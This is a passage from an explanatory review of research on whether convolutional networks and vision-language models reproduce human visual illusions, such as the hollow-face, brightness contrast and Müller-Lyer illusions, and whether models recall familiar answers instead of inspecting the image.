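With a physical slant of 40° and a field of view of 40°, the optical slant is 50° for the convex fold and 30° for the concave one. An observer who judged steepness from the dots alone, without correcting for the viewing angle, would therefore find the convex fold steeper.

The study builds on experiments by Wang and colleagues, who found human-like biases in convolutional networks trained only to reconstruct images of dotted surfaces, but not in networks that learned from the correct slants. The reconstruction networks could have represented the image's texture accurately without correcting for viewing angle, whereas the other networks had to learn the correction. The comparison shows that the training task affects the bias, but it doesn't show that either kind of network expects convex surfaces.

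To look for a surface convexity prior, we need to know how often each system mistakes ridges for valleys and valleys for ridges. Overall accuracy on this question varied greatly:

| System | Correct about ridge or valley |
|---|---|
| People | About 86% |
| Convolutional networks trained to reconstruct images | 96% |
| Twelve vision-language models available in May 2026 | 46–58% |
| Probe of the vision encoder in Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 96% |
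| Written answers of Qwen2.5-VL-3B after fine-tuning | 97% |

The vision-language models scored close to chance because they gave the same few answers regardless of the picture. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, for example, answered −45° for 301 of the 400 folds. Negative numbers mean valleys in the study's notation, so repeating this answer would look like a strong preference for concave surfaces even if the model only favored that number. Another model, Moondream, copied −23° from an example in the instructions. If the example had been +23°, the same habit could have made the model appear to prefer convex surfaces.

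The probe of Qwen2.5-VL-3B shows that its vision encoder passes on enough information to tell ridges from valleys, but the model fails to use this information in its written answers. As with the arcs, the probe's score doesn't show which interpretation the network would favour if the evidence were ambiguous.

Fine-tuning on 2,000 labelled pictures made Qwen's answers accurate enough for its errors to be informative. The model mistook ridges for valleys more often than valleys for ridges. The researchers say this asymmetry runs in the same direction as the human one, but the human finding they refer to is that convex folds look steeper. The result doesn't support a surface convexity prior, which would cause the model to mistake more valleys for ridges. It also comes from one model that had just trained on these pictures, so it is weak evidence of what the model had learned from photographs.

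The best pictures for this purpose would be folds seen through a narrow field of view. At 5°, people cannot tell ridges from valleys because the dots carry too little information. If a model still favoured "ridge" in that condition, the cause would be either an assumption that shapes are convex or a habit of giving that answer. Changing the signs, words and examples in the instructions could help show which.

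### A network that interprets faces

The most direct demonstration of the hollow-face illusion in a network comes from one that learned only about faces. In *Efficient inverse graphics in biological face processing*, Yildirim, Belledonne and colleagues (2020) started with a graphics program that produces a picture of a face from its three-dimensional shape, surface colouring, pose and lighting direction. They then trained a convolutional network to estimate those properties from the picture.

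To create training data, the program drew random values for the properties, rendered the resulting face and gave the network both the picture and the correct values. The trained network estimates all the properties in a single pass, without searching through possible scenes. Its output describes the shape and the light, so an experimenter can tell whether it has treated a face as hollow, which isn't possible from the identity that an ordinary face-recognition network outputs. Yildirim and colleagues report that their network accounts for the hollow-face illusion in people.

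The network could have learned this assumption from its training faces, which all protruded because they came from a statistical model of normal human heads. In the earlier formula for the hollow mask lit from above, the convex interpretation is more probable when f, the prior probability that a face is convex, exceeds a, the prior probability that light comes from above. With only convex faces in training, f is effectively 1, so the convex interpretation is more probable for any value of a below 1, and we can infer almost nothing from the illusion about what the network assumes about light.

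It also can't show that the network is biased towards seeing other objects as convex. The network shows that experience with faces alone could be enough to produce the illusion. But Rogers and Hughes note that people also see most hollow moulds as convex, including moulds of unfamiliar objects. A network that has learned only about faces doesn't explain this.

The human illusion also survives stronger contrary evidence. The network receives a single picture, whereas people looking at a real mask also get depth information from the differences between their two eyes' views. Grosjean, Rinkenauer and Jainta (2012), in *Where Do the Eyes Really Go in the Hollow-Face Illusion?*, asked people to look at the tip of the nose on virtual masks. Their eyes converged according to the depth they perceived, but the movement was slower for hollow masks than for normal ones, and only about half as large.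 The evidence from the two eyes therefore still had some influence, though it didn't determine what people saw.

Researchers could test the source of the network's assumption by changing its training faces, as Han and colleagues changed the lighting for their shape-estimating network. If half of the faces were hollow, f would fall to 0.5. If the training light also came mostly from above, the network should then tend to identify a hollow mask lit from above as hollow. If it still identified the mask as a protruding face, the cause would have to be something other than the frequency of convex faces in its training data.

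### Does one kind of convexity predict the other?

The results for outlines do not carry over to surfaces. The arcs and darts were flat, so a network could favour their convex sides without representing relief. The faces and folds had depth, but they did not test which side of a contour belonged to the object. The few results on surfaces also disagree. In the shading tests by Han and colleagues, Depth Anything produced convex shapes from ambiguous pictures, while two other networks tended to produce hollow shapes from the same pictures.

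Both preferences could still have a common origin in photographs of solid objects, which tend to have convex outlines as well as convex surfaces. To look for a connection, researchers could train a second set of probes on the 25 transformers to distinguish bulging surfaces from hollow ones in rendered scenes with clear depth cues, then apply those probes to ambiguous shading. Rotating each picture through a full circle would keep an assumption about the direction of light from being mistaken for a convexity prior. A shared cause would be plausible if the networks with the strongest preference for convex outlines also had the strongest preference for convex surfaces. Differences in the networks' overall quality could produce the same correlation, so the researchers would also need to compare networks that performed equally well on unambiguous pictures.

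## Do a network's illusions follow from the images it was trained on?

A network's preference for convex shapes, or any other human-like bias, could come from its training images, its design or the task it learned. Researchers can isolate the effect of the images by training copies of the same network on different images and giving each copy the same test, as Han and colleagues did when they changed the lighting. The comparison is most convincing when the sets of images differ in only one respect and researchers can predict from that difference which way the copies' answers should change.

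### Brightness in an artificial world

A grey patch looks lighter on a black background than on a white one, an effect called brightness contrast. Corney and Lotto investigated whether a network would show it after learning to judge surfaces under uneven light. The light that reaches the eye from a matte surface is

S = I × R,

where I is the illumination and R is the reflectance, the share of the light that the surface reflects. A patch with S = 0.3 could be a pale surface in dim light or a dark surface in bright light. Its surroundings help to decide between them, because neighbouring surfaces usually share the same light.

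Suppose the average surface reflects half of the light that falls on it. A background with a luminance of 0.2 then suggests an illumination of 0.4, so the patch, with a luminance of 0.3, has an estimated reflectance of 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. A background of 0.4 suggests an illumination of 0.8 and a reflectance of 0.375 for the patch. The same patch therefore seems paler on the darker background.

Corney and Lotto trained 50 networks, each with only four hidden units, on 20,000 artificial images of overlapping discs. The sizes of the discs followed the distribution found in natural scenes, and the illumination changed gradually across each image. The networks received only the luminance values and had to estimate the reflectance of the central patch. When the researchers showed them a patch with a luminance of 0.5 on plain backgrounds, the networks overestimated its reflectance by 0.36 on the darkest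 background and underestimated it by 0.17 on the lightest. Dark backgrounds also affect people's perception more than light ones do.

The training scenes explain the direction of these errors better than their size. In a related test, the networks estimated a reflectance of 0.32 for a patch with a luminance of 0.5 when light rings surrounded it. Illumination never exceeds 1 in the artificial world, so the patch's reflectance must be at least 0.5. An estimate of 0.32 is therefore impossible there and can't be the most probable interpretation of the image. The ring images looked little like the training images, so part of the error probably comes from how the networks extrapolate to unfamiliar pictures.

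Corney and Lotto also changed the training scenes. In a fifth of the original images, thin horizontal and vertical strips lay in front of the discs under separate lighting, like branches in front of a landscape. Networks trained with these strips showed White's illusion, in which grey segments replace parts of some black and white stripes. Brightness contrast should make the segment in a white stripe look lighter, because it has black stripes on both sides, but people see it as darker than the same grey in a black stripe. Other networks, trained without the strips, still showed brightness contrast but not White's illusion.

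Corney and Lotto explain that the networks learned to disregard surfaces at a different depth because the light on a foreground strip can't be used to infer the light on the surface behind it. White's figure can be seen as a grey bar on a white background, visible between black bars in front. If a network disregards the black bars, the grey bar's only neighbour is the white background, which makes the grey look darker.

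However, besides being lit differently from the rest of the scene, the strips added long, straight edges, which the scenes made only of discs lacked. Training another group of networks with strips under the same light as the discs would show whether separate lighting was necessary. Corney and Lotto give no figures for the networks trained without strips and describe the result as unpublished data.

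### Photographs and illusory squares

Photographs differ from artificial scenes in many ways, which makes it harder to tell which of their properties causes an illusion. Pang, Biggs O'May and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive coding feedback results in perceived illusory contours*, studied the Kanizsa square, an illusory square that people see between four notched discs. In their three-layer feedback network, each higher layer predicted the activity of the layer below, and the network adjusted its activity over many steps to reduce its prediction errors.

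The network first learned to reconstruct small photographs, then to distinguish real squares from sets of four notched discs turned in random directions. The training images never showed all four notches facing inward, which creates the illusion of a square, or all four facing outward, which doesn't. Because both arrangements were new to the network, unfamiliarity alone could not explain a difference in its responses to them.

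After 100 steps, the network gave "square" an average probability of 48% when the notches faced inward and 20% when they faced outward. Its reconstructions showed a faint square between the inward-facing notches. The faint square's inside and outside differed in brightness by about 2% of the full range, compared with 30% to 60% for a real square.

Pang and colleagues then trained the network from the start on squares and notched discs, without photographs. This version responded similarly whether the notches faced inward or outward. By contrast, networks trained only on photographs reconstructed a faint square, although the feedback settings had been chosen to favour the effect. The researchers conclude that these networks learned about contours from the photographs.

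A lack of variety could also explain why the shapes alone were not enough. The photographs contained many more colours, textures and objects than the drawings of squares and discs. Even in networks that had seen photographs, the illusion was weaker when the researchers left out the random noise they normally added to the drawings. They suggest that without noise, a network can memorise the shapes instead of learning something more general.

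Training on the photographs was not enough to produce the illusion either. Three networks without feedback also learned from the photographs and then the shapes, but they gave "square" a probability of at most 0.3% when the notches faced inward. These networks had learned to classify the photographs instead of reconstructing them, so feedback was not the only difference between them and the original network. But when Pang and colleagues switched off the original network's feedback, the illusion disappeared too.

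In their 2026 incomplete-cross study, Li and colleagues compared more closely matched sets of images. They trained one copy of their masked autoencoder further on photographs and the other on scrambled versions of the same photographs, so a simple lack of variety in the images is less likely to explain any difference between the copies.

The researchers tested both copies on 20 Kanizsa figures with straight or curved edges and scored how well the edges in each reconstruction matched those implied by the discs, with 1 for a perfect match. The copy trained on photographs averaged 0.52, and the one trained on scrambled images averaged 0.26. The scrambled-image copy's edges were less than a third as strong as the other's. It still completed some straight edges, so training on scrambled images had weakened the tendency to complete edges but not removed it.

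Further training on ordinary photographs can change a network too. In another test, Li and colleagues hid one of the rounded lobes on a circle. The error was lower when a reconstruction was closer to the shape in question:

| Network | Error against restored lobe | Error against smooth circle |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.050 | 0.074 |
| Trained further on photographs | 0.067 | 0.062 |
| Trained further on scrambled images | 0.122 | 0.022 |

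The original network slightly favoured restoring the lobe, but after more training on photographs it had almost no preference. Someone who compared the scrambled-image copy only with the original would have attributed this part of the change to the scrambling.

To find out where the change had occurred, the researchers exchanged parts of the two copies. A masked autoencoder has an encoder that processes the visible patches and a decoder that fills in the missing ones. For the cross, they measured the preference

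P = (E_straight − E_arm) / (E_straight + E_arm),

where E_straight and E_arm are the errors against a straight edge and a restored arm. P is 1 when the network restores the arm perfectly and −1 when it draws a perfect straight edge.

| Encoder trained on | Decoder trained on photographs | Decoder trained on scrambled images |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs | +0.83 | −0.59 |
| Scrambled images | −0.97 | −0.95 |

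On average, the network restored the arm only when both its encoder and decoder had learned from photographs. Training on scrambled images may have changed both parts. But parts trained separately may also fail to work together, so we can't tell from swapping them how much each contributed.

Li and colleagues trained only one copy on each set of images, so they can't rule out that the copies differed by chance. Both copies also started from a network that already completed shapes, so the experiment shows that training images can preserve or weaken this tendency, but not that they created it.

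### Why low-contrast motion looks slow

Even when a bias comes from the training images, it can be easy to misidentify the regularity behind it. People judge a moving pattern to be slower when its contrast is low, which Weiss and colleagues modeled as the effect of a prior for slow motion. In *But Still It Moves*, Rideaux and Welchman (2020) reproduced the bias in a network trained on images in which slow motion was no more common than fast motion.

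The researchers made six-frame clips by sliding small patches of 200 photographs across the frame in eight directions and at eight evenly spaced speeds, from 0.8 to 3.8 pixels per frame. They made 1,000 clips for each combination of speed and direction. The network, MotionNet, learned to identify the combination and was right about 80% of the time on new clips, compared with 1.6% for guessing. Its estimates of a moving pattern's speed fell as the pattern's contrast decreased. It also reproduced the illusion in which a thin rhombus seems to move diagonally at low contrast.

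The explanation lies in the photographs, where neighbouring points tend to have similar brightness. A slow clip shows nearly the same points in every frame, while a fast clip brings in more distant ones, so brightness varies more in the fast clip. Rideaux and Welchman measured this variation, which they call spatiotemporal contrast, in 5,000 clips and found a correlation of 0.19 with speed. The correlation is weak, but it makes low contrast a sign of slow motion.

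In Bayesian terms, the bias comes from the likelihood. As an invented example, suppose that slow and fast clips are equally common, and that 60% of slow clips and 40% of fast clips have low contrast. Then

P(slow | low contrast) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5) = 0.6.

Slow and fast motion are equally common in the training clips, yet "slow" is the better guess for a low-contrast clip. An experimenter who saw only the network's guesses might conclude that it had learned that slow motion was more common.

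MotionNet stores this association in its offsets, the constants that each unit adds to its weighted input, which favour the units for slow speeds. Suppose that the "slow" unit has an offset of 1 and the "fast" unit has none. At full contrast, a moving pattern contributes 10 to the "fast" unit and 8 to the "slow" unit, so "fast" has the higher total, 10 to 9. At a tenth of the contrast, the pattern contributes only 1 and 0.8, but the offset is still 1, so "slow" has the higher total, 1.8 to 1.

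Rideaux and Welchman then retrained the network on altered clips, with ten training runs for each version:

| Training clips | Frequency of speeds | Bias at low contrast |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | Equal | Towards slow |
| Contrast raised in slow clips and lowered in fast ones | Equal | Towards fast |
| Blurred photographs | Equal | Towards slow, stronger |
| Sharpened photographs | Equal | Towards slow, weaker |
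| Original photographs | Slow twice as common as fast | Towards slow |
| Original photographs | Fast twice as common as slow | Towards slow |

Reversing the relationship between speed and contrast reversed the bias. Blurring makes neighbouring points more alike and sharpening makes them less alike, so their effects also fit the explanation. If the bias came mainly from the frequency of speeds, we would expect making fast clips more common to reverse it, but it did not.

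The frequency of speeds could still matter if it were more uneven. The most common speed appeared only twice as often as the least common, and Rideaux and Welchman acknowledge that the distribution of speeds has some effect on what a network learns. If nearly all the clips were fast, the network might be biased towards fast speeds even at low contrast.

They also tested whether people rely on the link between contrast and speed. Eight people compared the speeds of two striped patterns. Lowering the contrast of one pattern made it look slower. Making its speed fluctuate around the same average made people's judgements even less consistent, but did not reliably make the pattern look slower. If people combined an uncertain measurement with a prior expectation of slow motion, the fluctuating pattern should have looked slower too.

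This result counts against the slow-motion prior in people, but it is less conclusive than the retraining experiments. The study had few participants, and the two kinds of uncertainty may not be equivalent. A person could measure speed accurately at each moment and still find the average of a fluctuating speed hard to judge. A prior for slow motion would then have little influence.

The photographs also affected how MotionNet processed direction. All eight directions were equally common in the clips, but more of the network's first-layer units responded best to horizontal or vertical motion than to diagonal motion. When Rideaux and Welchman rotated the photographs by 45° before making the clips, more units responded best to diagonal motion. Training on randomly placed round dots, which have no main orientation, removed the difference, and stretching the dots horizontally and vertically brought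 it back. The uneven response to motion therefore came from the orientation of edges in the still images.

### Common orientations

Measurements in *The tilt illusion arises from an efficient reallocation of neural coding resources* show that horizontal and vertical orientations are more common than oblique ones in photographs of natural and human-made surroundings. People notice a small tilt away from horizontal more easily than the same tilt away from a diagonal. Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, found a similar pattern in networks trained to recognise objects, which are more sensitive to features that occur more often in images.

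Benjamin and colleagues show mathematically that gradient descent, the usual method of training a network by adjusting its weights in small steps, favours sensitivity to common features. Roughly, a common feature affects more of these steps, so the network learns to represent it more precisely. This happens whether or not the training images have labels. Limited capacity could also favour common features, because a system does best to devote more of that capacity to them, but the effect doesn't require it.

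This is a general reason to expect networks trained on similar photographs to share some sensitivities with people. Uneven sensitivity can also contribute to biased judgements, but it doesn't have to. A network could detect smaller tilts near horizontal than near a diagonal without tending to judge lines as more horizontal than they are. MotionNet adds evidence of cause and effect, because the directions it favoured turned with the photographs when they were rotated.

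### Rotating snakes and the scintillating grid

Researchers have found that networks can respond to two other well-known illusions in human-like ways, but they have not tested whether different training images would change those responses. The first is the rotating snakes illusion, a still picture of coloured rings that seem to turn. In *Illusory Motion Reproduced by Deep Neural Networks Trained for Prediction*, Watanabe, Kitaoka and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict the next frame of videos that visitors to Disney World had filmed with cameras on their caps. They then gave it 20 identical copies of the still picture and measured the movement between the frames it predicted.

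In the network's predictions, the rings rotated in the direction that people see. When one picture contained four rings, some turned clockwise and others anticlockwise, again matching what people see. The network predicted very little movement in control pictures, which were made from the same shapes and colours but look still to people.

The illusory rotation appeared only after training on about 400,000 frames, ten times as many as the network needed to predict the motion of a real propeller. It therefore did not come from the network's design alone. But this doesn't show which properties of the videos mattered. The cameras moved with the visitors' heads, so an obvious comparison would be to train another copy on videos from fixed cameras.

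The second is the scintillating grid, in which grey bars cross on a black background with a white disc at each crossing. Dark spots seem to flash inside the discs. In *ImageNet-trained deep neural networks exhibit illusion-like response to the Scintillating grid*, Sun and Dekel (2021) tested two networks trained to classify about 1.3 million photographs. They darkened the discs in steps from white to black and measured how much the networks' internal features differed from those for white discs.

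As the discs darkened, the distance in one of the networks, VGG-19, peaked when they were at 45% of full brightness and then fell, rather than growing steadily as might be expected. The network therefore represented black discs as more similar to white ones than some grey discs were. The other network, ResNet-101, gave similar results. Sun and Dekel compare this with the dark spots that people see in white discs.

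A simpler explanation is that grey discs are hard to distinguish from the grey bars, which were at 50% of full brightness. A network could represent black and white discs as similar because both stand out from the bars. Removing the bars eliminated the effect on average, but this does not rule out the simpler explanation, because without bars, only the darkest discs blend into the black background. The results with wavy bars are more informative, because those bars were just as grey but the effect was much weaker, as the illusion is in people. Sun and Dekel also kept a thin pale outline around the discs and varied its width, and they consider it less likely that the effect arises because the discs are hard to see.

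### Same photographs, different illusions

The reverse comparison keeps the training images the same and changes the network or its task. Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2019), in *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained six networks on one set of photographs. Some learned to remove noise, some to remove blur and some to remove both, and the networks had either two or four hidden layers. Each network's output was an image, so the researchers could check whether it made identical grey patches lighter or darker. The table gives the number of illusions, out of five, for which the change matched what people see:

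| Task | Two hidden layers | Four hidden layers |
|---|---|---|
| Remove noise | 4 | 3 |
| Remove blur | 5 | 4 |
| Remove both | 5 | 5 |

Training on photographs is evidently enough to produce many human-like brightness effects, even in small networks that never learned to recognise objects. But which illusions a network reproduced also depended on its task and number of layers. For example, all six networks reproduced White's illusion, but the four-layer network trained to remove noise failed to reproduce two others.

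A second readout revealed a larger difference between the networks and people, which the grey figures alone would not have shown. In a colour-matching experiment, a person sees a patch on a coloured background and adjusts another patch, on a neutral background, until the two look the same. Gomez-Villa and colleagues simulated this by adjusting the second patch until the network's response to it equalled its response to the first. The patch's apparent colour shifts away from the background colour in people, but it shifted towards the background colour in the six networks. In the four-layer networks, the shift was about as large as the human one.

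One cause may be that the networks partly blur the image. The researchers used a simple linear filter to approximate a network that removed both noise and blur. The filter accounted for about 94% of the energy of the network's responses to photographs, and within each colour channel it acted much like a blur. Blurring mixes some of the background's colour into the patch, which would shift the patch's colour in the direction the researchers found.

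They also tested a 17-layer network from another team, which removed noise almost perfectly. It barely changed the illusion figures, and only two of the five grey illusions shifted in the direction people perceive. In Corney and Lotto's networks, by contrast, the illusions became stronger as the networks got better at their task.

The difference between the two tasks explains the contrast. Corney and Lotto asked their network for a surface's reflectance, which the image does not fully determine, so even an ideal network would have to guess and would sometimes be wrong. A network that removes noise has to return the original pixel values, so an ideal one would leave a noise-free illusion figure unchanged. Training on the same photographs can therefore strengthen an illusion or remove it, depending on what counts as a correct answer.

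By this reasoning, a network that learns to compare pixel values should be able to avoid brightness contrast. In *Evaluating Model Perception of Color Illusions in Photorealistic Scenes*, Mao, Tang and Suhr (2024) trained several image classifiers to judge whether two rectangles were identical and, if not, which was darker. The 6,000 training images contained no illusions. The classifiers were right on more than 95% of new images without illusions, but did worse on images whose backgrounds mislead people.

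This shows that a classifier can make errors on illusions without having seen any, and without learning from people's mistaken answers. The training images may still have mattered. Mao and colleagues define an illusion as an image for which people's judgements differ from the pixel values. Leaving out such images removes many of the cases in which the contrast between a rectangle and its background gives the wrong answer. In the images that remain, a rectangle that is darker relative to its background will usually have darker pixels too. A classifier could learn to rely on contrast, do well on the training images and fail on the illusions.

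The published accuracies also count every wrong answer equally, so they don't show how often the classifiers made the same error as people. Researchers could test the shortcut explanation by training the same classifiers on images where each background's brightness was chosen independently of the rectangles. Relative contrast would then be a less reliable guide, and the errors should become less common. Mao and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained LLaVA, a vision-language model, on illusion images with answers based on the pixel values. More than 90% of its answers on new contrast illusions then matched the pixel values.

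## Does a vision-language model see an illusion or remember it?

A vision-language model has usually learned from books and web pages that print the Müller-Lyer figure beside an explanation that the lines are equal but one looks longer. A model that recognises the figure can answer "they are equal" or "the top one looks longer" without comparing the lines. The networks that Gomez-Villa and colleagues trained could not do this because they had learned only from photographs.

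To find out whether a model compares the lines, an experimenter can add a lookalike, which has the same fins as the classic figure but one line that is obviously longer. The possible ways of answering then lead to different patterns:

| How the model answers | Classic figure, "Which is longer?" | Classic figure, "Which looks longer?" | Lookalike, "Which is longer?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the lines accurately | Same | Same | Longer line |
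| Compares them with a human-like bias | Illusory side | Illusory side | Longer line |
| Has that bias but also knows the explanation | Same | Illusory side | Longer line |
| Recognises the figure and recalls the explanation | Same | Illusory side | Same |

On the classic figure, a model that relies entirely on recall gives the same answers as one that has a human-like bias and knows about the illusion, so telling them apart requires the lookalike.

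### Early results

*Grounding Visual Illusions in Language* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2023) tested 12 models on 100 pictures based on 16 published illusions. In one task, a model judged two identical objects twice, once alone and once surrounded by inducers, the elements that create the illusion. The researchers counted the answers as human-like if the model said "same" without the inducers and "different" with them. Many answers were unusable because the models called the objects different even without the inducers.

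In two model families with four sizes each, larger models gave more human-like answers, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.98 depending on the family and the task. But larger models tend to make fewer basic mistakes, which also raises the share of human-like answers. They may have remembered more about the figures, too, since these came from research papers and websites.

*The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) tested eight models on ten illusions and a lookalike of each. The lookalikes included arrows of very different lengths, a grid that actually contained grey squares, and a duck that could not also be seen as a rabbit. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro Vision recognised the real illusions, but they also reported illusions in most of the lookalikes, and in nearly all of them when the question began "In the following visual illusion".

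That phrase was false for the lookalikes, so the models may have been accepting what the user told them, but this can't explain the errors they made without the phrase. The three models also reported illusions in some plain control pictures that did not imitate any famous figure. The question alone may have suggested an illusion, since people rarely ask which of two blocks is brighter unless it is a trick question.

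### Familiar pictures with a real change

In *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025) asked models both how each picture actually was and how it appeared. They also used lookalikes of the illusions, and 52 people confirmed that the pictures had the intended effects.

GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 21 of the 28 genuine illusions, and Claude 3.5 did so for 17. On the lookalikes of those same figures, GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for only three of 21, and Claude for none of 17. The models usually answered that objects of different sizes were the same size and that one of them appeared larger, just as they had for the genuine illusions. The majority answer among people was right for every lookalike.

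We would expect this pattern from recall, but it is firm evidence only about the answer "same". In a lookalike, the circle that should appear larger really is larger, so a model can answer the question about appearance correctly either by recalling the illusion or by looking.

In *Vision Language Models Are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) altered familiar images, for example by adding a fifth leg to a puma or a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. Across seven tasks, five models from 2025 answered an average of 17% of the questions correctly, and 76% of the time they gave the answer that would have been right for the unaltered image.

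One of the tasks used six classic illusions. The models could name all six figures and state the usual question and its answer. They answered correctly for 78% of the original figures but only 24% of the versions altered to reverse the correct answer. GPT-4.1 had the largest gap, scoring 92% on the originals and 5% on the altered versions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better on the altered figures (66%) than on the originals (43%), so it was not simply repeating the textbook answer.

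A real illusion can also make a model call unequal lines equal. If fins make the top line look 10% longer and the bottom line really is 10% longer, the two will look about the same length. An altered figure is therefore most informative when the real difference is large enough for people to see easily despite the inducers.

Models can also miss a change without having memorised anything about the picture. Vo and colleagues drew grids from scratch, so the models could not have memorised them. The number of circles or tally marks followed a regular pattern, except in one cell. The models counted the contents of that cell correctly only 22% of the time, and more than half of their wrong answers fit the surrounding pattern.

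Other results from the study do suggest that recognition matters. Printing a title such as "Ebbinghaus illusion" above the picture lowered average accuracy by 4.5 percentage points. Removing the background raised it from 17% to 38%, although this may also have made the relevant object easier to find. Telling the models to rely only on the image raised accuracy by just 1.9 points.

### Graded changes and matched controls

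Sun and colleagues built the VI-Probe test set from 27 illusions of size, colour and orientation. Each original figure has altered versions at ten strengths, in which the correct answer is reversed, and matching control images with the inducers removed.

The researchers measured each model's polarity-flip consistency, which is the share of pictures for which it gave opposite replies to the "same" and "different" questions described earlier. They also measured polarity-flip accuracy, the share for which both replies were correct. GPT-5 scored 92% for consistency and 61% for accuracy. For the 31% of pictures that make up the difference, both replies were wrong, so it evidently treated the questions as opposites but misjudged the picture.

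To measure the effect of the inducers, Sun and colleagues calculated an "illusion multiplier". Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is

R = |A(original illusion) − A(altered illusion)| / |A(original control) − A(altered control)|,

where A is polarity-flip accuracy. For GPT-5, this is (91.7 − 4.5) / (96.6 − 52.2) = 1.97, so its accuracy fell about twice as far when the inducers were present. Four of the 15 models show how much the results varied:

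| Model | Original illusion | Altered illusion | Average | Original control | Altered control | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92% | 4% | 48% | 97% | 52% | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 68% | 28% | 48% | 89% | 49% | 1.01 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | 51% | 48% | 84% | 62% | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22% | 14% | 18% | 74% | 11% | 0.13 |

GPT-5, Opus and Haiku all averaged 48% on the illusions, but GPT-5 nearly always gave the answer that fits the original figure, while Haiku did about equally well on both versions. GPT-5 answered both versions correctly only 4% of the time, which is far too low to be guesswork, since random guessing would get both right 25% of the time.

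Sun and colleagues propose that GPT-5 repeats its answers because memory overrides vision, Opus because the two compete, and the Qwen2.5 models because they have trouble processing the image.

R alone does not establish these causes. A model that answered "same" to every picture would have an R of 1, the value the researchers associate with competition. Haiku's R is low because its accuracy on the illusions barely changed, whereas Qwen's is low because its accuracy on the controls collapsed. The separate accuracies are more informative than the ratio.

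The graded versions give better evidence about GPT-5. Its accuracy on altered illusions stayed between 0% and 5% however strong the alteration was, whereas Opus's rose from 22% to 40%. Sun and colleagues also measured how strong a change had to be for people to notice it about 95% of the time, and many models kept giving the original answer when the change was well above that level. A human-like illusion that happened to cancel the real difference would not explain those answers.

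But the strength scale is hard to interpret. GPT-5's accuracy on the controls fell from about 70% to 25% as strength increased, even though a larger difference should be easier to detect.

### How resemblance competes with evidence

VI-Probe varies the size of the change, but a model's tendency to recall an answer may also depend on how closely the picture resembles a famous figure. *Quantifying Semantic Priors vs Visual Evidence in Visual Language Models* introduces IlluQuant, a dataset that varies both. The study fits psychometric functions, which are curves showing how the probability of an answer changes with some property of the picture. In a simple version,

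P(familiar answer) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b + ms − nv))),

where s is the resemblance to the famous figure, v is the strength of the visual evidence against the familiar answer, and b, m and n are constants fitted to the model's answers. If m = 4 and n = 1, for example, raising s by 0.5 adds 2 to the exponent, so v would have to rise by 2 to cancel the effect. The study found that stronger cues to the familiar figure made errors much more common. The visual evidence had to become several times stronger to offset even part of this effect.

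Response curves could also help separate recall from a perceptual bias. Suppose an experimenter starts with a Müller-Lyer figure whose bottom line is much longer and gradually changes it until the top line is much longer. A model with a human-like bias would switch its answer from "bottom" to "top" before or after the point where the lines are equal, and swapping the fins would move the switch to the other side of that point. A model that recalled "they are equal" would keep giving that answer over a wide range of length differences, whichever line was longer.

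A model may give the familiar answer without relying on the picture, because what it has learned from text already favors that answer. This tendency is called a "language prior". *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* tests for it by pairing each question with three images, one that fits the answer suggested by text alone and two that require the model to use the image. People were nearly always right, but GPT-4o scored 66%.

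Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Believing*, found that models differ in their default answers, so one list of "familiar" answers can't fit them all. They asked each model every question without an image and treated its answer as that model's prior. Then they added the image and measured how often the model repeated that answer, counting only questions where the answer was wrong. In one picture, a boy has written 110 as the answer to a sum, and most models asked to report what he wrote gave the correct sum, 114.

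The repetition rate was 26% for GPT-5.5 and 30% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Asking one open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to reason step by step raised its rate from 43% to 48%.

The same check would be useful for illusions. If a model is asked, without a picture, whether two orange circles are the same size and answers "yes", it may give the textbook answer to the Ebbinghaus figure without recognising it.

The two kinds of test can rank models differently. Ma and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-72B repeated the answer it had given without an image less often than the 7B version did (37% against 55%). When Vo and colleagues tested models on altered versions of familiar images, the larger model gave the familiar answer more often (68% against 53%). A larger model may recognise more subjects and have stronger expectations about them, but also be better at using an image that contradicts a general assumption.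 So we can't conclude that recall simply increases or decreases with size.

### Eight ways of asking

Watanabe varied both the pictures and the instructions, using 300 new drawings of 25 classical illusions and eight different instructions. One instruction stated a false fact, one asked a neutral question, one warned the model not to be fooled by appearances, and one asked about the physical fact. Three others told the model that the picture was an illusion, what kind it was, or what it was called. The last stated the true answer and asked how the picture looked "even so".

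Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 each answered with thinking off and on. The study used three wordings of each instruction and repeated every question 16 times, which gave 115,200 answers per setting. The answers about the physical fact were very different from those about appearance:

| Model setting | Illusory answers about the physical fact | Illusory answers about appearance, after the truth | Illusions whose effect depended on the drawing, after the truth |
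|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, thinking on | 0.6% | 87% | 16 of 25 |
| Sonnet, thinking off | 0.4% | 89% | 13 of 25 |
| Haiku, thinking on | 3% | 81% | 14 of 25 |
| Haiku, thinking off | 13% | 71% | 6 of 25 |

Naming the illusion or explaining its kind did not reduce the models' illusory answers. Knowing that the Müller-Lyer lines are equal does not make them look equal to people either. Among questions about appearance, only the warning reduced the models' illusory answers.

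The last column uses D and Δ, which control for side preferences and recognition of the figure. After Sonnet with thinking had been told the truth, its average D was 0.85, meaning that when it named a side, it chose the illusory one 85% of the time. Haiku without thinking scored 0.55, close to the 0.5 that a fixed preference for one side would produce.

Recognition explains some of the answers well. All four settings reported the illusion in almost every control image of the Fraser spiral, the Pinna-Brelstaff rings and the Ouchi pattern. They also reported a triangle in at least 90% of Kanizsa figures whose notches faced outward, where people see none. Sonnet reported a triangle more often in these figures than in the real illusion. In a check before the main experiment, the models named the illusion and its typical answer in their summarized thinking before they replied.

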